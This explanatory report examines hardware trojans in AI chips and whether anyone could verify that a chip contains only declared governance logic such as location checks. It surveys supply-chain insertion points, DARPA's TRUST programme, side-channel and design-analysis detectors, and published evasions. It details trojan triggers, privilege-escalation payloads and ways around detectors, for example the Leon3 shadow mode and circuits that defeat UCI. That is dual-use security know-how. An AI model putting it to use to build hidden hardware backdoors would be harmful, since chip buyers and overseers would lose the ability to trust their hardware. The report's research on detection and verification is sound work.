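# Hardware trojans and whether anyone can verify that an AI chip contains only its declared governance logic

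## How a chip is made and where hidden circuits can enter

A hardware trojan is a deliberate, hidden change to the circuits of a computer chip. Someone who designs, lays out or manufactures the chip adds or alters a few components. The chip then works normally until a rare condition occurs, then does something its buyer did not agree to. Defence agencies have worried about such circuits since the mid-2000s, mostly because companies design chips in one country and have them made in another.

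The same worry now applies to the processors that train and run AI models. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and smugglers have repeatedly got around the rules. Researchers and legislators have therefore proposed building controls into the chips. Governance logic here means circuits or firmware (low-level software stored on the device) that report, verify or limit how or where someone uses an AI chip. A buyer who accepts a declared control still has to ask whether the chip contains anything undeclared, and whether anyone could check.

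### A chip that answers location queries

The simplest example of governance logic is a location check. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes one in which the chip opens an encrypted internet connection to a server at a known location, called a landmark. The server sends the chip a challenge, typically a fresh random number, and the chip signs its response with a private key that no other chip has. The server checks the signature to confirm which chip replied and measures how long the reply took. Signals in glass fibre travel roughly 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of ten milliseconds means the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. Repeating the check with several landmarks narrows down the chip's location.

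Location verification has a precision of somewhere between 10 and 1,000 kilometres, according to *Location Verification for AI Chips* from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. That is still good enough to help enforce export controls. The check probably needs no new circuits. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe it as a firmware update that would cost under $1 million to develop. A rudimentary prototype already exists for Nvidia's H100 chip, and Nvidia is developing its own version. A US bill, the Chip Security Act, would require some form of location verification for exported AI chips.

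None of this is a trojan, because it is all declared. But the check requires a secret key on the chip and a channel to the outside, and some versions can also restrict the chip. IAPS mentions "region locking", which would disable or slow down a chip if its location can't be confirmed. Anyone who wanted to spy on the chip or switch it off would want these same parts. Where they already exist, a hidden function can be tiny, perhaps just one extra condition that triggers the declared lock.

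### Trigger and payload

A typical trojan has two parts: a trigger that detects a rare condition and a payload that acts once the trigger fires. *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs* (2025) gives an example that takes only a couple of lines of code. The trigger fires when the upper four bits of a data byte mirror the lower four. The payload then blocks the signal that resets a counter, and errors accumulate over later transmissions. This trigger is poorly hidden, since 16 of the 256 possible bytes are palindromes and any varied test data would soon include one, but the example shows how little an attacker has to write. Researchers also use language models to generate trojans, as in *CITADEL* (2026), because detection tools need realistic examples and writing them by hand is slow.

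The usual payloads leak a secret, raise a program's privileges or disable the chip. On the chip with the location check, the obvious secret to leak is its signing key. A trojan can raise privileges by changing the single stored bit that records whether the running program is an ordinary one or part of the operating system. *A2*, by Yang, Hicks and colleagues, targets that bit because changing it gives an attacker the most power for the least circuitry. Other payloads wear the chip out early or corrupt its results. *HAMLOCK* (2025) demonstrates a variant of corruption for AI chips, in which a few neurons in a neural network signal that a special input is present, and trojans in the hardware detect the signal and falsify the network's output.

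Engineers call a trigger combinational if it depends only on the values present at one moment. They call it sequential if it needs a series of events over multiple clock cycles, according to *An Automated Framework for Generating Stealthy Cell-Embedded Hardware Trojans* (2026). *Silencing Hardware Backdoors*, by Waksman and Sethumadhavan, instead sorts triggers into "cheat codes" and "ticking timebombs". A cheat code is a secret input that arrives either as one value or in pieces over time, and a ticking timebomb fires a set time after the chip powers on. Of the 19 digital entries in a hardware backdoor competition that the paper cites, eleven used a single value as the trigger, five used a sequence (one broke when it received the letters "new haven" in order), and three used a timebomb.

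This distinction affects who can carry out an attack. A timebomb needs no further help, so it works even on a machine that only trusted staff touch. Someone has to deliver a cheat code after the chip is in use, which is difficult in a guarded data centre. A location check would remove much of that difficulty, because it has an outside server routinely send numbers to the chip. These numbers should look random, so the chip's owner could not tell if one of them were a cheat code.

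### From the specification to the buyer

A company building an AI chip starts with a specification, a document in which engineers, planners and important customers settle what the chip should do. If a government requires a location check, the specification includes that requirement. Everything in the specification is declared, at least to those allowed to read it.

Engineers then write the RTL (register-transfer level) code, which describes what values the chip stores and how they change with each tick of its clock. Trippel, Shin and colleagues, in *Bomberman*, put this work at 500 years of engineering for a chip on a 7 nm process node (a node is a manufacturing generation, and a smaller number means denser circuits). To save time, companies hire more engineers and buy ready-made blocks such as processor cores and encryption units. Trippel and colleagues cite an estimate of more than 90 blocks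 in a typical system-on-chip. Any of these engineers or suppliers could slip in a few lines of malicious code. The colleagues who review the code and the verification engineers who simulate it are best placed to notice, but modern chips ship with many accidental bugs, which suggests that these checks could miss deliberate changes too. Waksman and Sethumadhavan add that companies often accept outside blocks because they pass validation tests, without reading the code for malice.

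A synthesis tool converts the RTL into a netlist, the list of logic gates and the connections between them, much as a compiler turns source code into a program. The tool's maker, or anyone able to edit the netlist, could add gates at this point. The designer has a good defence, because software can check whether the netlist and the RTL describe the same function. This check misses a trojan that was already in the RTL, because the netlist and the RTL both contain it.

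The next step is layout. Digital chips are built from standard cells, small ready-made circuits such as NAND gates, which layout software arranges and connects with wires. Filler cells, which have no logic function, occupy the remaining space. The design house may do this work itself or hire a third party, which gives another group access to the design. The result is a GDSII file, a geometric drawing of every layer of the chip, which the designer can again compare with the netlist.

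Up to this point the design company could in principle inspect everything. It then sends the file to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips from other companies' layouts, because few designers can afford a factory. Yang and colleagues cite a forecast that a line for the smallest transistors of 2020 would cost $20 billion to set up. The layout determines a set of masks, the patterned plates that print each layer onto a silicon wafer. According to *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026), an interceptor could alter the file on its way to the foundry, an intruder could get into the foundry's file storage, or an employee could replace one standard cell with another. A single person with access to the files can make the change, and the normal production process will then build it into the chips.

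An attacker at the foundry is more constrained than one inside the design company. Yang and colleagues assume that the foundry attacker has only the drawing and must reverse-engineer part of it to learn which wires matter. This attacker cannot enlarge the chip or move its existing parts, and can only alter circuits already there or add new ones in the open spaces. That can be enough, because A2, the trojan Yang and colleagues designed, needs as little as one added gate.

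After manufacture, technicians test the chips and seal them in packages. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the US standards agency NIST, treats testing as a critical stage because a corrupt tester could let bad chips through. It also holds that nobody can add circuits to the chip itself once it is packaged. The data on the chip can still change. The vendor loads standard data and sensitive items such as cryptographic keys in a step called provisioning, and firmware updates can follow for as long as the chip is in service.

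The chip is then sold, often more than once. It may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, according to *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), a Georgetown University CSET interview about chip smuggling. The user receives a sealed package and usually has neither the RTL nor the layout to compare it with.

### Four claims in one

The statement that a chip "contains only the specified logic" combines four claims about the chip's path from specification to buyer, and a different set of parties could make each one false.

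| Claim | What has to be true | Main suspects |
|---|---|---|
| Specification claim | The declared functions are acceptable | The designer, and any government that sets requirements |
| Layout claim | The layout implements the specification and nothing else | The designer, its suppliers of blocks and tools, and the designer's government |
| Silicon claim | The manufactured chip matches the layout | The foundry, and anyone who handles the files or masks |
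| Firmware claim | The firmware and settings loaded later add nothing | The vendor, and whoever else can issue updates |

The specification claim is more a matter for negotiation than engineering. A buyer may read that the chip will shut down outside approved countries, believe it, and still refuse to buy it. The other three claims are technical, and evidence for one does little to support the others. Photographs that match the layout perfectly would clear the foundry of tampering, but they would match just as well if the designer's own file contained a trojan. Dorschel and colleagues explicitly assume that the design is benign when it leaves the design house. An audit of the RTL has the opposite limitation, because it cannot show what happened to the masks.

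A foreign state that buys American AI chips with governance logic required by American law, such as a location check, has more reason to worry about the designer and the US government than about the foundry. Most people who buy from a foreign foundry worry about the foundry. The state therefore most needs to settle the layout claim, and for that it cannot treat the designer's own files as a golden reference, the field's term for a chip, layout or model that investigators assume is clean and compare others against.

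Tehranipoor's lecture slides, *Hardware Trojan*, consider three parties who might cheat: the supplier of circuit blocks, the developer who assembles the chip, and the foundry. There are seven combinations in which at least one of them cheats, and each calls for different defences. The customer for an off-the-shelf chip faces the worst case, in which none of the three can be trusted.

Rekhi and colleagues also score conspiracies among the parties for severity. A conspiracy of designer, integrator (who combines the design's components) and manufacturer scores 10. Without the manufacturer the score falls to 8, and without the designer it falls to 6. They say that only the order of the scores is meaningful, but that order makes the designer the most dangerous member. The argument is that a designer knows the internals well enough to pick a trigger condition that almost never occurs, whereas a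 manufacturer has to insert extra hardware, which is easier to find. The claim about designers is solid, but the claim about manufacturers is weaker because the cell swap that Dorschel and colleagues study adds no hardware.

The firmware claim is the easiest to overlook. The NIST paper leaves provisioning and deployment out of its analysis of trojans, which is reasonable if the question is who can add circuits. But if a firmware update can add a location check to an existing chip, as Avellar and Grunewald propose, an update could also add an undeclared function. A finding about firmware therefore holds only until the next update, whereas a finding about the silicon stays true of that chip because the silicon is permanent.

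### Why ordinary testing cannot settle it

Companies already test chips heavily, but not to find out whether a chip does anything it should not. Tests after manufacture check for defects such as a broken connection, and they exercise the gates that the design contains. They do not search for gates that somebody added. Simulation before manufacture checks that the design does what the specification requires, but not whether it does something more. Tehranipoor notes that the specification sets bounds on what can count as a bug, while unwanted functions have no bounds. The buyer of a block wants to know that it does what its specification lists, "nothing less, nothing more", and the "nothing more" is harder to verify.

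Trying every possible input can take too long to be a practical way of finding a hidden trigger. Suppose the chip's location check accepts a 64-bit number as its challenge, and one value shuts the chip down. There are 2<sup>64</sup> possible values, or about 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup>. At a billion values a second, trying them all would take about 585 years, and on average the tester would find the right one after half that time.

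Someone with a million identical chips could divide up the work and test every value of a 64-bit trigger in about five hours. But each additional bit doubles the tester's work and takes the attacker almost no extra effort. With a 128-bit trigger, the same million chips would need around 10<sup>16</sup> years.

A narrow input does not help the tester much either. A machine can try all 256 values of a one-byte input port in less than a microsecond, but a trigger that waits for eight particular bytes in the right order brings the number of possible inputs back to 2<sup>64</sup>. Waksman and Sethumadhavan point out that an attacker can also spread those bytes over a long period, in almost any arrangement, so trying every run of eight consecutive bytes would not rule out the trigger.

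This approach does not work against timebombs, because no input sets them off. According to Trippel and colleagues, typical simulations run for millions of clock cycles, and a one-gigahertz chip completes a million cycles in a millisecond. On such a chip, a timebomb with a 56-bit counter that advances every cycle would go off after about 2.3 years. Waksman and Sethumadhavan conclude that no validation technique can detect a timebomb. That seems too strong, since a mathematical proof can in principle cover every future cycle. However, Trippel and colleagues report that the closest commercial tools cannot handle the number of states involved.

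A tester who hits the trigger by luck must still notice the result. A payload that shuts the chip down is easy to notice, but one that transmits a key through a tiny antenna on the chip, an example from Tehranipoor's slides, leaves every ordinary output correct.

Testing still forces the attacker to include a trigger, which requires circuitry. A trojan without a trigger is always active, and Trippel and colleagues regard such trojans as trivial to detect. According to Yang and colleagues, a more elaborate trigger hides the trojan better during operation but also disturbs the surrounding circuit more, and measurements or a visual inspection might then reveal the trojan.

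## 2005 to 2012: The Pentagon's warning, DARPA's TRUST program and side-channel tests

In 2005, the Pentagon's advisers doubted that anyone could reliably find a trojan's trigger circuitry in a finished chip. *High Performance Microchip Supply* (2005), a report by a Defense Science Board task force, examined where the US military got its chips. Production was moving abroad as the cost of a factory for the densest chips approached $3 billion. Taiwan had about two-thirds of the world's foundry capacity and China had 8%. The US military's share of all chip purchases had fallen from 7% in the 1970s to 1 or 2%, too little to influence where companies built factories.

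The task force feared that a foreign foundry could hide "Trojan horses" in military chips, or shift the spacing of their lines slightly so that they wore out early. Soviet agents had already done something similar in the early 1980s, when they intercepted typewriters on their way to the US embassy in Moscow and altered them, which gave the Soviets a copy of every document typed on them.

The report claims that "trust cannot be added to integrated circuits after fabrication", because neither electrical tests nor reverse engineering can reliably detect alterations. It supports this with a briefing slide by Randy Goodall of the industry consortium Sematech, which is thin evidence. Goodall thought that testing a chip's signals was probably as hard as the travelling salesman problem, for which nobody knows an efficient exact method. Scanning a packaged chip would require nanometre resolution,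 and the package would add a lot of noise. Both arguments are about tests that leave the chip intact, so they don't show that reverse engineering fails. Later researchers used reverse engineering by photographing opened chips.

The Pentagon already had a stopgap, the Trusted Foundry Program, under which it paid IBM for a fixed amount of manufacturing each year whether or not it used all of it. The task force approved of the program only as a temporary measure, and it accepted that the military would still have to trust mass-produced commercial chips. More than a decade later, a participant in a National Academies workshop noted that government policy on trusted suppliers covered custom chips but not off-the-shelf parts. Almost everyone who buys AI chips buys them off the shelf.

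The task force also wanted the Pentagon to keep its detection methods secret, because an attacker who knows the test can design around it. Secrecy makes sense for a buyer protecting itself, but it would be a problem for two governments trying to agree on whether a chip is free of trojans, since each would have to trust the other's result without knowing how it was obtained.

### DARPA tries to measure trust

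DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, responded with a program called TRUST in Integrated Circuits. In *DARPA "TRUST in IC's" Effort* (2007), Dean Collins, deputy director of the office in charge, assumed that the attacker was a nation with a modern chip industry, skilled people and plenty of patience. Collins said in Defense One's *Building trust into integrated circuits* (2008) that a thousand extra transistors could do "very interesting things" and would probably go unnoticed among a billion. Some companies could already take a chip apart and list exactly what was in it, but this could take six months, and DARPA wanted the same answer much faster. It hoped eventually to give purchasing officials a single number for trust that they could weigh alongside price.

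The program covered three places where an attacker could make changes, which DARPA's *Trust in Integrated Circuits* (2008) describes as separate tasks:

- **Design of custom chips.** Collins thought this was perhaps the hardest task, because commercial design tools generally don't look for extra functions. One partial remedy was to run the same design through tools from different vendors and compare the results.
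- **Manufacture at an untrusted foundry.** Contractors had to strip a single chip with nine or more layers and match what they found to the layout.
- **Field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs).** The customer sets the logic of these chips by loading a file called a bitstream. Nobody had a way to check that file without relying on the chip's vendor.

In the terms used earlier, the design task addresses the layout claim and the foundry task addresses the silicon claim.

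DARPA tested its contractors on chips with hidden changes that the government knew about. A red team led by MIT Lincoln Laboratory played the attacker, the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute produced the test chips, and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory devised the scoring. Every contractor worked on the same chips, so DARPA could compare their results.

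The scoring used the probability of detection, which is the share of real changes that a test flags, and the probability of false alarm, which is the share of harmless items that it flags. Making a test more sensitive raises both, so neither number means much alone. According to DARPA's *TRUST* page, any change to the chip counted as something to detect, whether or not it looked like a trojan, so contractors did not have to guess what an attacker wanted. But they did have to ignore harmless changes, such as the extra metal that foundries routinely add to make polishing more even.

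Collins gave the example of a chip with a million transistors, two of them rogue. One test examines individual transistors and flags one rogue and four legitimate ones, for a detection rate of 50% and a false alarm rate of four in a million. Another test can only flag an entire adder, a block of 2,048 transistors. Both rogues are in the adder, so the detection rate is 100%, but the test also flags 2,046 legitimate transistors, about 500 times as many false alarms as the first test.

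### What the targets required

*Metrics for TRUST in Integrated Circuits* (Wilt, Meitzler and DeVale, 2008) lists the first-phase targets. Contractors had 480 hours of combined human and machine time to examine a chip of 100,000 transistors. They had to detect 90% of altered transistors in the foundry and FPGA tasks and 80% in the custom design task. In all three tasks, they could flag at most one unaltered transistor in 1,000. The program had three one-year phases, and in each new phase contractors had to examine larger chips in less time, with lower rates of missed alterations and false alarms.

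These rates are less impressive than they sound because they are per transistor. One false alarm per 1,000 transistors allows about 100 false alarms on a chip with 100,000 transistors. If the errors were independent, the chance of a clean chip producing no alarms would be 0.999<sup>100,000</sup>, or less than 10<sup>−43</sup>. Someone would have to investigate every flagged transistor before calling the chip clean. At the same rate, a chip with a billion transistors would produce a million false alarms, and AI chips now have tens of billions of transistors.

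Wilt and colleagues also calculated that, to show a 90% detection rate with 90% confidence, a contractor had to find every planted transistor in a test with at least 21, or 913 in a test with 1,000. They pointed out that a supplier's good record proves nothing, because an attacker may leave many designs alone and alter only the one that matters. A buyer of AI chips can therefore infer little about one generation from a clean audit of the previous one.

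The scheme assumes that somebody has a trusted version of the design, whether the specification, the RTL or the finished layout. The test compares the output of the untrusted step with that version. The Pentagon could usually provide one, but a state that distrusts the designer would have to start from the specification.

DARPA does not appear to have released the TRUST program's results. Its public page describes the phases and the scoring but gives no detection rate, false alarm rate or inspection time that any contractor achieved.

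### Why most alarms can be false

Even a good test produces mostly false alarms if trojans are rare. Suppose that a test judges whole chips, catches 99% of bad ones and wrongly flags 1% of good ones, and that one chip in 10,000 is bad. For a million chips the results would be:

| | Bad chips | Good chips | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 99 | 9,999 | 10,098 |
| Passed | 1 | 989,901 | 989,902 |
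| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are real, or about 1%, so an alarm alone doesn't justify accusing a supplier, let alone a government. The test is still useful because a chip that passes has about a one in a million chance of being bad, and only about 10,000 chips need expensive laboratory work instead of a million.

A second test with the same error rates would raise the share of alarms that are real to about half, provided its mistakes were independent of the first test's. Wilt and colleagues warn that results from different techniques may be correlated, and that ignoring this makes the combination look better than it is. For example, a good chip that draws unusual power because of a manufacturing quirk will still do so when measured again.

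The example also assumes that bad chips turn up one at a time, as they would if somebody swapped parts in a warehouse. But a foundry that changes the masks affects every chip it prints from them. In *An On-Chip Technique to Detect Hardware Trojans and Assist Counterfeit Identification*, Lecomte, Fournier and Maurine therefore assume that trojans come in whole production lots. A tester can then average over many chips to reduce random differences, but has no clean chip from the lot to compare them with.

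### Programs that followed TRUST

DARPA's next program, IRIS (Integrity and Reliability of Integrated Circuits), dealt with chips whose full design the Pentagon did not have. Contractors had to work out what such a chip did and whether it would last. Their task was closer to that of a foreign buyer of AI chips than anything in TRUST was. The Information Sciences Institute again supplied the test designs, about ten over three years, according to USC Viterbi's *Good Chip, Bad Chip, Evil Chip* (2011).

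SHIELD, a later DARPA program, dealt with counterfeits and swapped parts. The idea was to put a tiny extra chip containing a secret key inside each package, so that a buyer could query it to confirm that the part was genuine. This does not protect against a trojan inserted by the genuine manufacturer.

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, tried to make it harder for a foundry to insert a trojan. Its approach, split manufacturing, has an untrusted foundry make the transistors and the lowest layers of wiring, and a trusted plant add the upper layers. The foundry sees the gates but not all the connections between them, so it has more trouble working out where to put a trojan. *Benchmarking of Hardware Trojans and Maliciously Affected Circuits* (Shakya, He and colleagues, 2017) lists this among techniques that make insertion harder but take up chip area, use more power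 or slow the chip. Split manufacturing protects a designer from a foundry, but it doesn't protect a customer from the designer, who knows every connection.

A later Defense Science Board task force rejected the idea of a Pentagon-owned foundry because it would cost too much. Circuits Assembly's *DoD Task Force Says No to Trusted Foundry* reports that the task force instead recommended using commercial foundries under a strategy that "does not rely exclusively on trust", which meant the military needed good tests.

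### Fingerprinting chips by their power use

A side channel is a physical by-product of computation, such as power draw or delay, that someone can measure from outside the chip. Measuring side channels may reveal a trojan even if it never activates. Its gates still leak a little current, and a trigger that checks for a particular value switches some of its own gates as the signals around it change.

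Agrawal, Baktir and colleagues (2007), in *Trojan Detection using IC Fingerprinting*, turned this into a test. UNM's *HOST Hardware Trojans III* (2017), a set of course slides from the University of New Mexico, gives the formula for power behind it:

*P* = (½*CV*<sup>2</sup> + *QV*) *fN* + *IV*

Here *V* is the supply voltage, *C* the capacitance that each switching gate charges, *Q* the charge the gate wastes while switching, *f* the clock frequency, *N* the amount of switching and *I* the leakage current. Only the first term grows with the clock frequency, so a tester can slow the clock to make the leakage of extra gates stand out, or speed it up to emphasise their switching.

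No two clean chips draw exactly the same power, because manufacturing makes some transistors slightly thicker, longer or leakier than others. Agrawal and colleagues treat this process variation as noise and the trojan as a faint signal within it. The tester takes a few chips from a batch, runs the same inputs on each and records their power draw over time. Averaging repeated measurements removes most of the instrument error and leaves the real differences between chips.

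The tester then destroys those few chips, removing one layer at a time and comparing a scan of each layer with the original masks. If the chips are clean, their power records become the golden reference for the rest of the batch, which only has to pass a statistical comparison and is not destroyed. The comparison concentrates on the patterns in which clean chips barely differ. A trojan that is invisible in total power may show up there, because process variation does little to hide it.

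Agrawal and colleagues tested fingerprinting on simulated encryption circuits with process variation of up to ±7.5% and trojans that took up between 0.01% and 10% of the chip. They could detect trojans a thousand to ten thousand times smaller than the main circuit. However, Lecomte and colleagues object that such early fingerprinting work relied on simulations without measurement noise.

Size is the more serious limit. On a circuit of 100,000 transistors, 0.01% is ten transistors, which would be an excellent result. On a chip with a billion, it is 100,000, a hundred times the extra thousand that worried Collins. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledged that finding smaller trojans in chips with tens or hundreds of millions of transistors would require companies to design chips differently. According to the New Mexico slides, progress in manufacturing makes the problem worse because smaller transistors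 vary more and each one contributes a smaller share of the total. Some trojans, such as the one-gate A2, are far below any such threshold.

### Attempts to beat the noise

One response was to measure signal delay instead of total power, since a trojan that taps a wire slightly slows the signal on it. Jin and Makris, whose 2008 work the New Mexico slides summarise, simulated 10,432 path delays in an encryption circuit, reduced them to three combined measures, and drew a boundary around the values from clean chips. They treated any chip outside it as suspect. Their trojans covered between 0.13% and 0.76% of the circuit, which made them larger than the smallest ones Agrawal and colleagues tried.

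Another response was to measure smaller regions, because a trojan accounts for a larger share of the current near it than of the whole chip's current. In work from 2010 that the same slides describe, Aarestad and colleagues measured current at four points on each of 45 real chips at the 65 nm node. They plotted the current at one point against the current at another, fitted a line through the clean measurements, and flagged measurements more than three standard deviations from it. Correcting for differences in wiring resistance let them catch more trojans, but the correction needed special circuits on the chip. Their test trojans were also transistors that drew a steady 8 to 62 microamps on command, which made them easier to find than a circuit designed to stay hidden.

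Sensors inside the chip have the same drawback. *Experimental Analysis of a Ring Oscillator Network for Hardware Trojan Detection* reports that small on-chip oscillators, whose frequency shifts when nearby circuits disturb the power supply, revealed planted trojans in 40 manufactured chips. This works for a designer who distrusts the foundry, but a buyer who suspects the designer would be relying on sensors the designer built. Nguyen, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *Creating a Backscattering Side Channel to Enable Detection of Dormant Hardware Trojans*, avoid this problem by sending a radio signal at the chip from outside and analysing the reflection, which changes as the circuits inside switch.

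These methods are hard to rank because, according to Shakya and colleagues, researchers mostly tested them on trojans they had made themselves, made different assumptions about noise and reported success in different ways. Shakya and colleagues also expect high process variation at advanced nodes to cause many false positives and false negatives, which would make the methods less reliable for AI chips made at those nodes.

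Even a perfect measurement would support only the claim that the silicon matches the design, because the golden reference comes from chips that the tester has compared with the designer's masks. A foreign state could still open a few AI chips, inspect them more thoroughly by other means, and then use power fingerprinting to check that thousands of others behave the same way.

### Power measurements in 2026

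In *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (January 2026), Thummala, Winton and colleagues try to make this kind of screening practical for routine use. They propose it as a middle tier between functional tests, which are fast but miss trojans, and laboratory analysis, which takes days to weeks per device. They recorded the power use of a small microcontroller while it encrypted data, 2,000 times with normal firmware and 2,000 times with tampered firmware.

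They then trained a pair of neural networks on 1,600 of the normal recordings. One network generates fake recordings and the other learns to tell them from real ones. After training, the second network can score how normal any new recording looks, so the method needs no examples of trojans. The researchers used the other 400 normal recordings to set the alarm threshold. They tested four kinds of tampering together and then, with 1,000 recordings each, separately:

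| Change to the firmware | Caught at 1% false alarms | Caught at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| All four changes together | 93.2% | 97.1% |
| Extra computation when the input starts with one particular byte | 100% | 100% |
| Added delay after encryption | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| One flipped bit in every output | 52.6% | 70.1% |
| Hidden command that returns a secret | 0% | 0% |

The hidden command went undetected because the test never used it. Thummala and colleagues included it to show that power screening covers only code that runs during the measurement. Of the others, the flipped bit was the hardest to detect from power measurements, but a functional test that compares the output with the correct answer would find it at once.

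The 93.2% figure is weak evidence about how well tests can detect hardware trojans. All the recordings came from one chip in one session, so the study leaves out the variation between chips that has limited side-channel tests since 2007. The paper refers to the share of tampered devices caught, but it measured the share of recordings. The tampering was also in firmware, with no change to the circuit. This could bias the results either way, since an unused command in memory draws no extra power, whereas an unused circuit leaks current. The authors acknowledge that they need to test more devices and sessions.

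Even if the test performed as reported, most alarms would be false wherever bad chips are rare. A new firmware version can also change the power pattern enough to require new reference recordings from chips known to be clean. A buyer of AI chips who relied on this test might have to repeat those recordings after every update.

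## 2008 to 2026: Trojans in the design itself and the tools that search for them

Power fingerprinting and DARPA's foundry tests start from a trusted design, so they cannot find a trojan that came from the designer, a supplier of ready-made blocks or a design tool. Finding one requires examining the design itself, and since 2008 researchers have built trojans of this kind and tools to detect them.

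### A processor with a hidden way in

In *Designing and implementing malicious hardware* (2008), King, Tucek and colleagues altered the source code of Leon3, an open-source processor. When one version detected a secret sequence of bytes, it stopped checking whether a program was allowed to access a given part of memory. An ordinary program could then find its own record in the operating system's memory and give itself full control of the machine. This took 959 extra gates in a design of 1,787,958, an increase of 0.05%, and 68 lines of code on top of about 11,000.

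Another version used 1,341 extra gates to add a "shadow mode", which let the processor run hidden instructions from a reserved part of its cache, out of sight of the operating system. The attacker sent these instructions over the network in an unsolicited packet. The operating system would discard the packet, but it first had to read it to verify a checksum, and reading it set off the trigger. When someone then typed the password "letmein", the hidden instructions let that person into any account and unloaded themselves.

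King and colleagues ran this processor with Linux on a development board and carried out the login attack. The attack slowed their benchmark programs by 1.34% on average, compared with 1.32% when the intruder logged in with the correct password. Almost all of the slowdown therefore came from what the intruder did after logging in. Keeping shadow mode on permanently slowed the programs by 13%, which an owner might notice.

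The attacker supplies the instructions after the chip is made, so the same few gates can serve purposes that nobody had planned. An inspector who found the gates would know that the chip had a hidden way in, but not what it was for.

### Circuits that the tests never use

A trojan has to stay inactive while the design company runs its tests, so Hicks, Finnicum and colleagues (2010), in *Overcoming an Untrusted Computing Base*, looked for circuits that the tests never use. They showed that an attacker can easily evade a check that only lists the lines of code no test executes. In their example, two control bits choose the output. Tests with the bits set to 00, 01 and 10 execute every line and always give the right answer, but setting them to 11 triggers the attack.

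Their own method, unused circuit identification (UCI), compares signals instead. Suppose that a signal *d* is 1 if the running program belongs to the operating system and 0 if it is an ordinary program, and that a circuit should simply pass *d* on. A trojan forces the output to 1 when three trigger bits, *a*, *b* and *c*, are all 1:

| Trigger bits | Output if *d* = 0 | Output if *d* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
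| At least one of *a*, *b* and *c* is 0 | 0 | 1 |
| *a*, *b* and *c* are all 1 | **1** | 1 |

If no test sets all three trigger bits to 1, the output equals *d* in every test. UCI lists every pair of signals in which one feeds into the other, runs the tests, and drops a pair as soon as its signals differ. If a pair remains at the end, a plain wire between its signals would have passed every test, so the logic between them is suspicious.

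Hicks and colleagues put three trojans into Leon3, one at a time, and analysed its core pipeline. Each version had just over 3,000 pairs. The tests that came with the processor reduced this to 103 or 110, and two further sets of tests reduced it to 39 or 46. Each trojan was still on the list, along with 38 harmless pairs. Their system, BlueChip, removed all the flagged logic without engineers having to investigate it, and had software do that logic's work if a program needed it. This stopped all three attacks and slowed programs by less than 2% on average, though the processor could not continue after one of the attacks.

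In 2011, about a year after UCI appeared, Sturton, Hicks and colleagues showed in *Defeating UCI* how to evade it. They used a program to generate small circuits with two trigger inputs and found 2,317 that misbehaved only when both inputs were 1 and that UCI would not flag. The smallest has two gates and acts as an ordinary AND gate until both trigger inputs are 1. UCI misses it because the normal answer appears only at the output, so no earlier signal in the circuit matches it.

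They then used a circuit from this collection to build a backdoor in Leon3 that gave a program operating-system privileges when a particular instruction ran twice in a row. The change added 19 lines of code and removed 7. The processor still passed the official certification tests for its type. UCI did not flag the backdoor, but only after Sturton and colleagues added a test that used the chosen instruction once, because UCI had detected that the existing tests never used it. They argue that an insider would know the tests and choose a more common instruction. That is plausible, and the attack needs only an instruction that the tests use but never run twice in a row. They also considered several repairs to UCI and found circuits that evaded each one.

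### Inputs that almost never affect the output

Two tools from 2013 looked for the trigger's inputs instead. One was FANCI, by Adam Waksman, Matthew Suozzo and Simha Sethumadhavan of Columbia University, which measures how often each input affects the output. In the table above, changing *a* changes the output only if *b* and *c* are both 1 and *d* is 0. That is one of the eight combinations of the other three inputs, so *a* has a "control value" of 1/8. The control value of *d* is 7/8, because it affects the output unless all three trigger bits are 1.

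Real triggers are longer. If this one had 32 bits, each trigger bit would affect the output in only one of about 4.3 billion combinations. FANCI calculates control values for the signals in a design, estimating them from a sample of truth-table rows because the full tables are far too large. It combines each signal's values into a score and flags the signals with low scores.

The other tool is *VeriTrust* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2013). It treats the cases that the tests did not cover as blanks and checks whether some way of filling them in would make an input irrelevant. If the tests cover every case in the table's first row but neither case in its second, filling the second row with 0 and 1 makes *a*, *b* and *c* irrelevant, so VeriTrust flags them. Unlike UCI, VeriTrust gives the same result however an attacker arranges the gates.

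Zhang and colleagues tried VeriTrust on 33 trojans, 24 in source code and 9 in netlists, using 17 test programs. It flagged all 33, while UCI missed several, including four of those in netlists. They counted a trojan as found if any part of it appeared on the list of suspects, which someone would still have had to check. VeriTrust does not search for trojans that replace part of the chip's normal function, because ordinary tests are likely to reveal the missing function.

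FANCI needs no tests, which matters to a state that distrusts the designer. UCI and VeriTrust rely on tests and on the assumption that one or a few employees are malicious but the people who write and run the tests are honest. If a government had ordered the trojan, the test team might be complicit.

*A Red Team/Blue Team Assessment of Functional Analysis Methods* (Waksman, Rajendran and colleagues, 2014) describes a contest in which other research groups tried to defeat FANCI. The attackers submitted their own designs, so the defenders had no clean version for comparison and sometimes no source code. The defenders had about three days for all the designs and spent roughly an hour on each one after running the tool. They found every backdoor that relied on a rare trigger, including one triggered by a 66-bit code.

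In the contest, FANCI missed most of the backdoors that were often active, such as one that switched on with the chip's reset signal. FANCI does not look for such backdoors, and Waksman and colleagues recommend combining it with ordinary testing. The contest is better evidence than a test on trojans written by the tool's makers. However, most of the designs were small, and some of the larger ones would have taken more than three days to analyse fully. Every design contained exactly one backdoor, so the contest could not measure how often FANCI would lead an inspector to report a backdoor in a clean design.

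### The DeTrust reply

The contest also showed that FANCI had trouble with designs that stored intermediate results many times. In *DeTrust*, Zhang, Yuan and Xu (2014) turned this weakness into a general method for evading both FANCI and their own VeriTrust.

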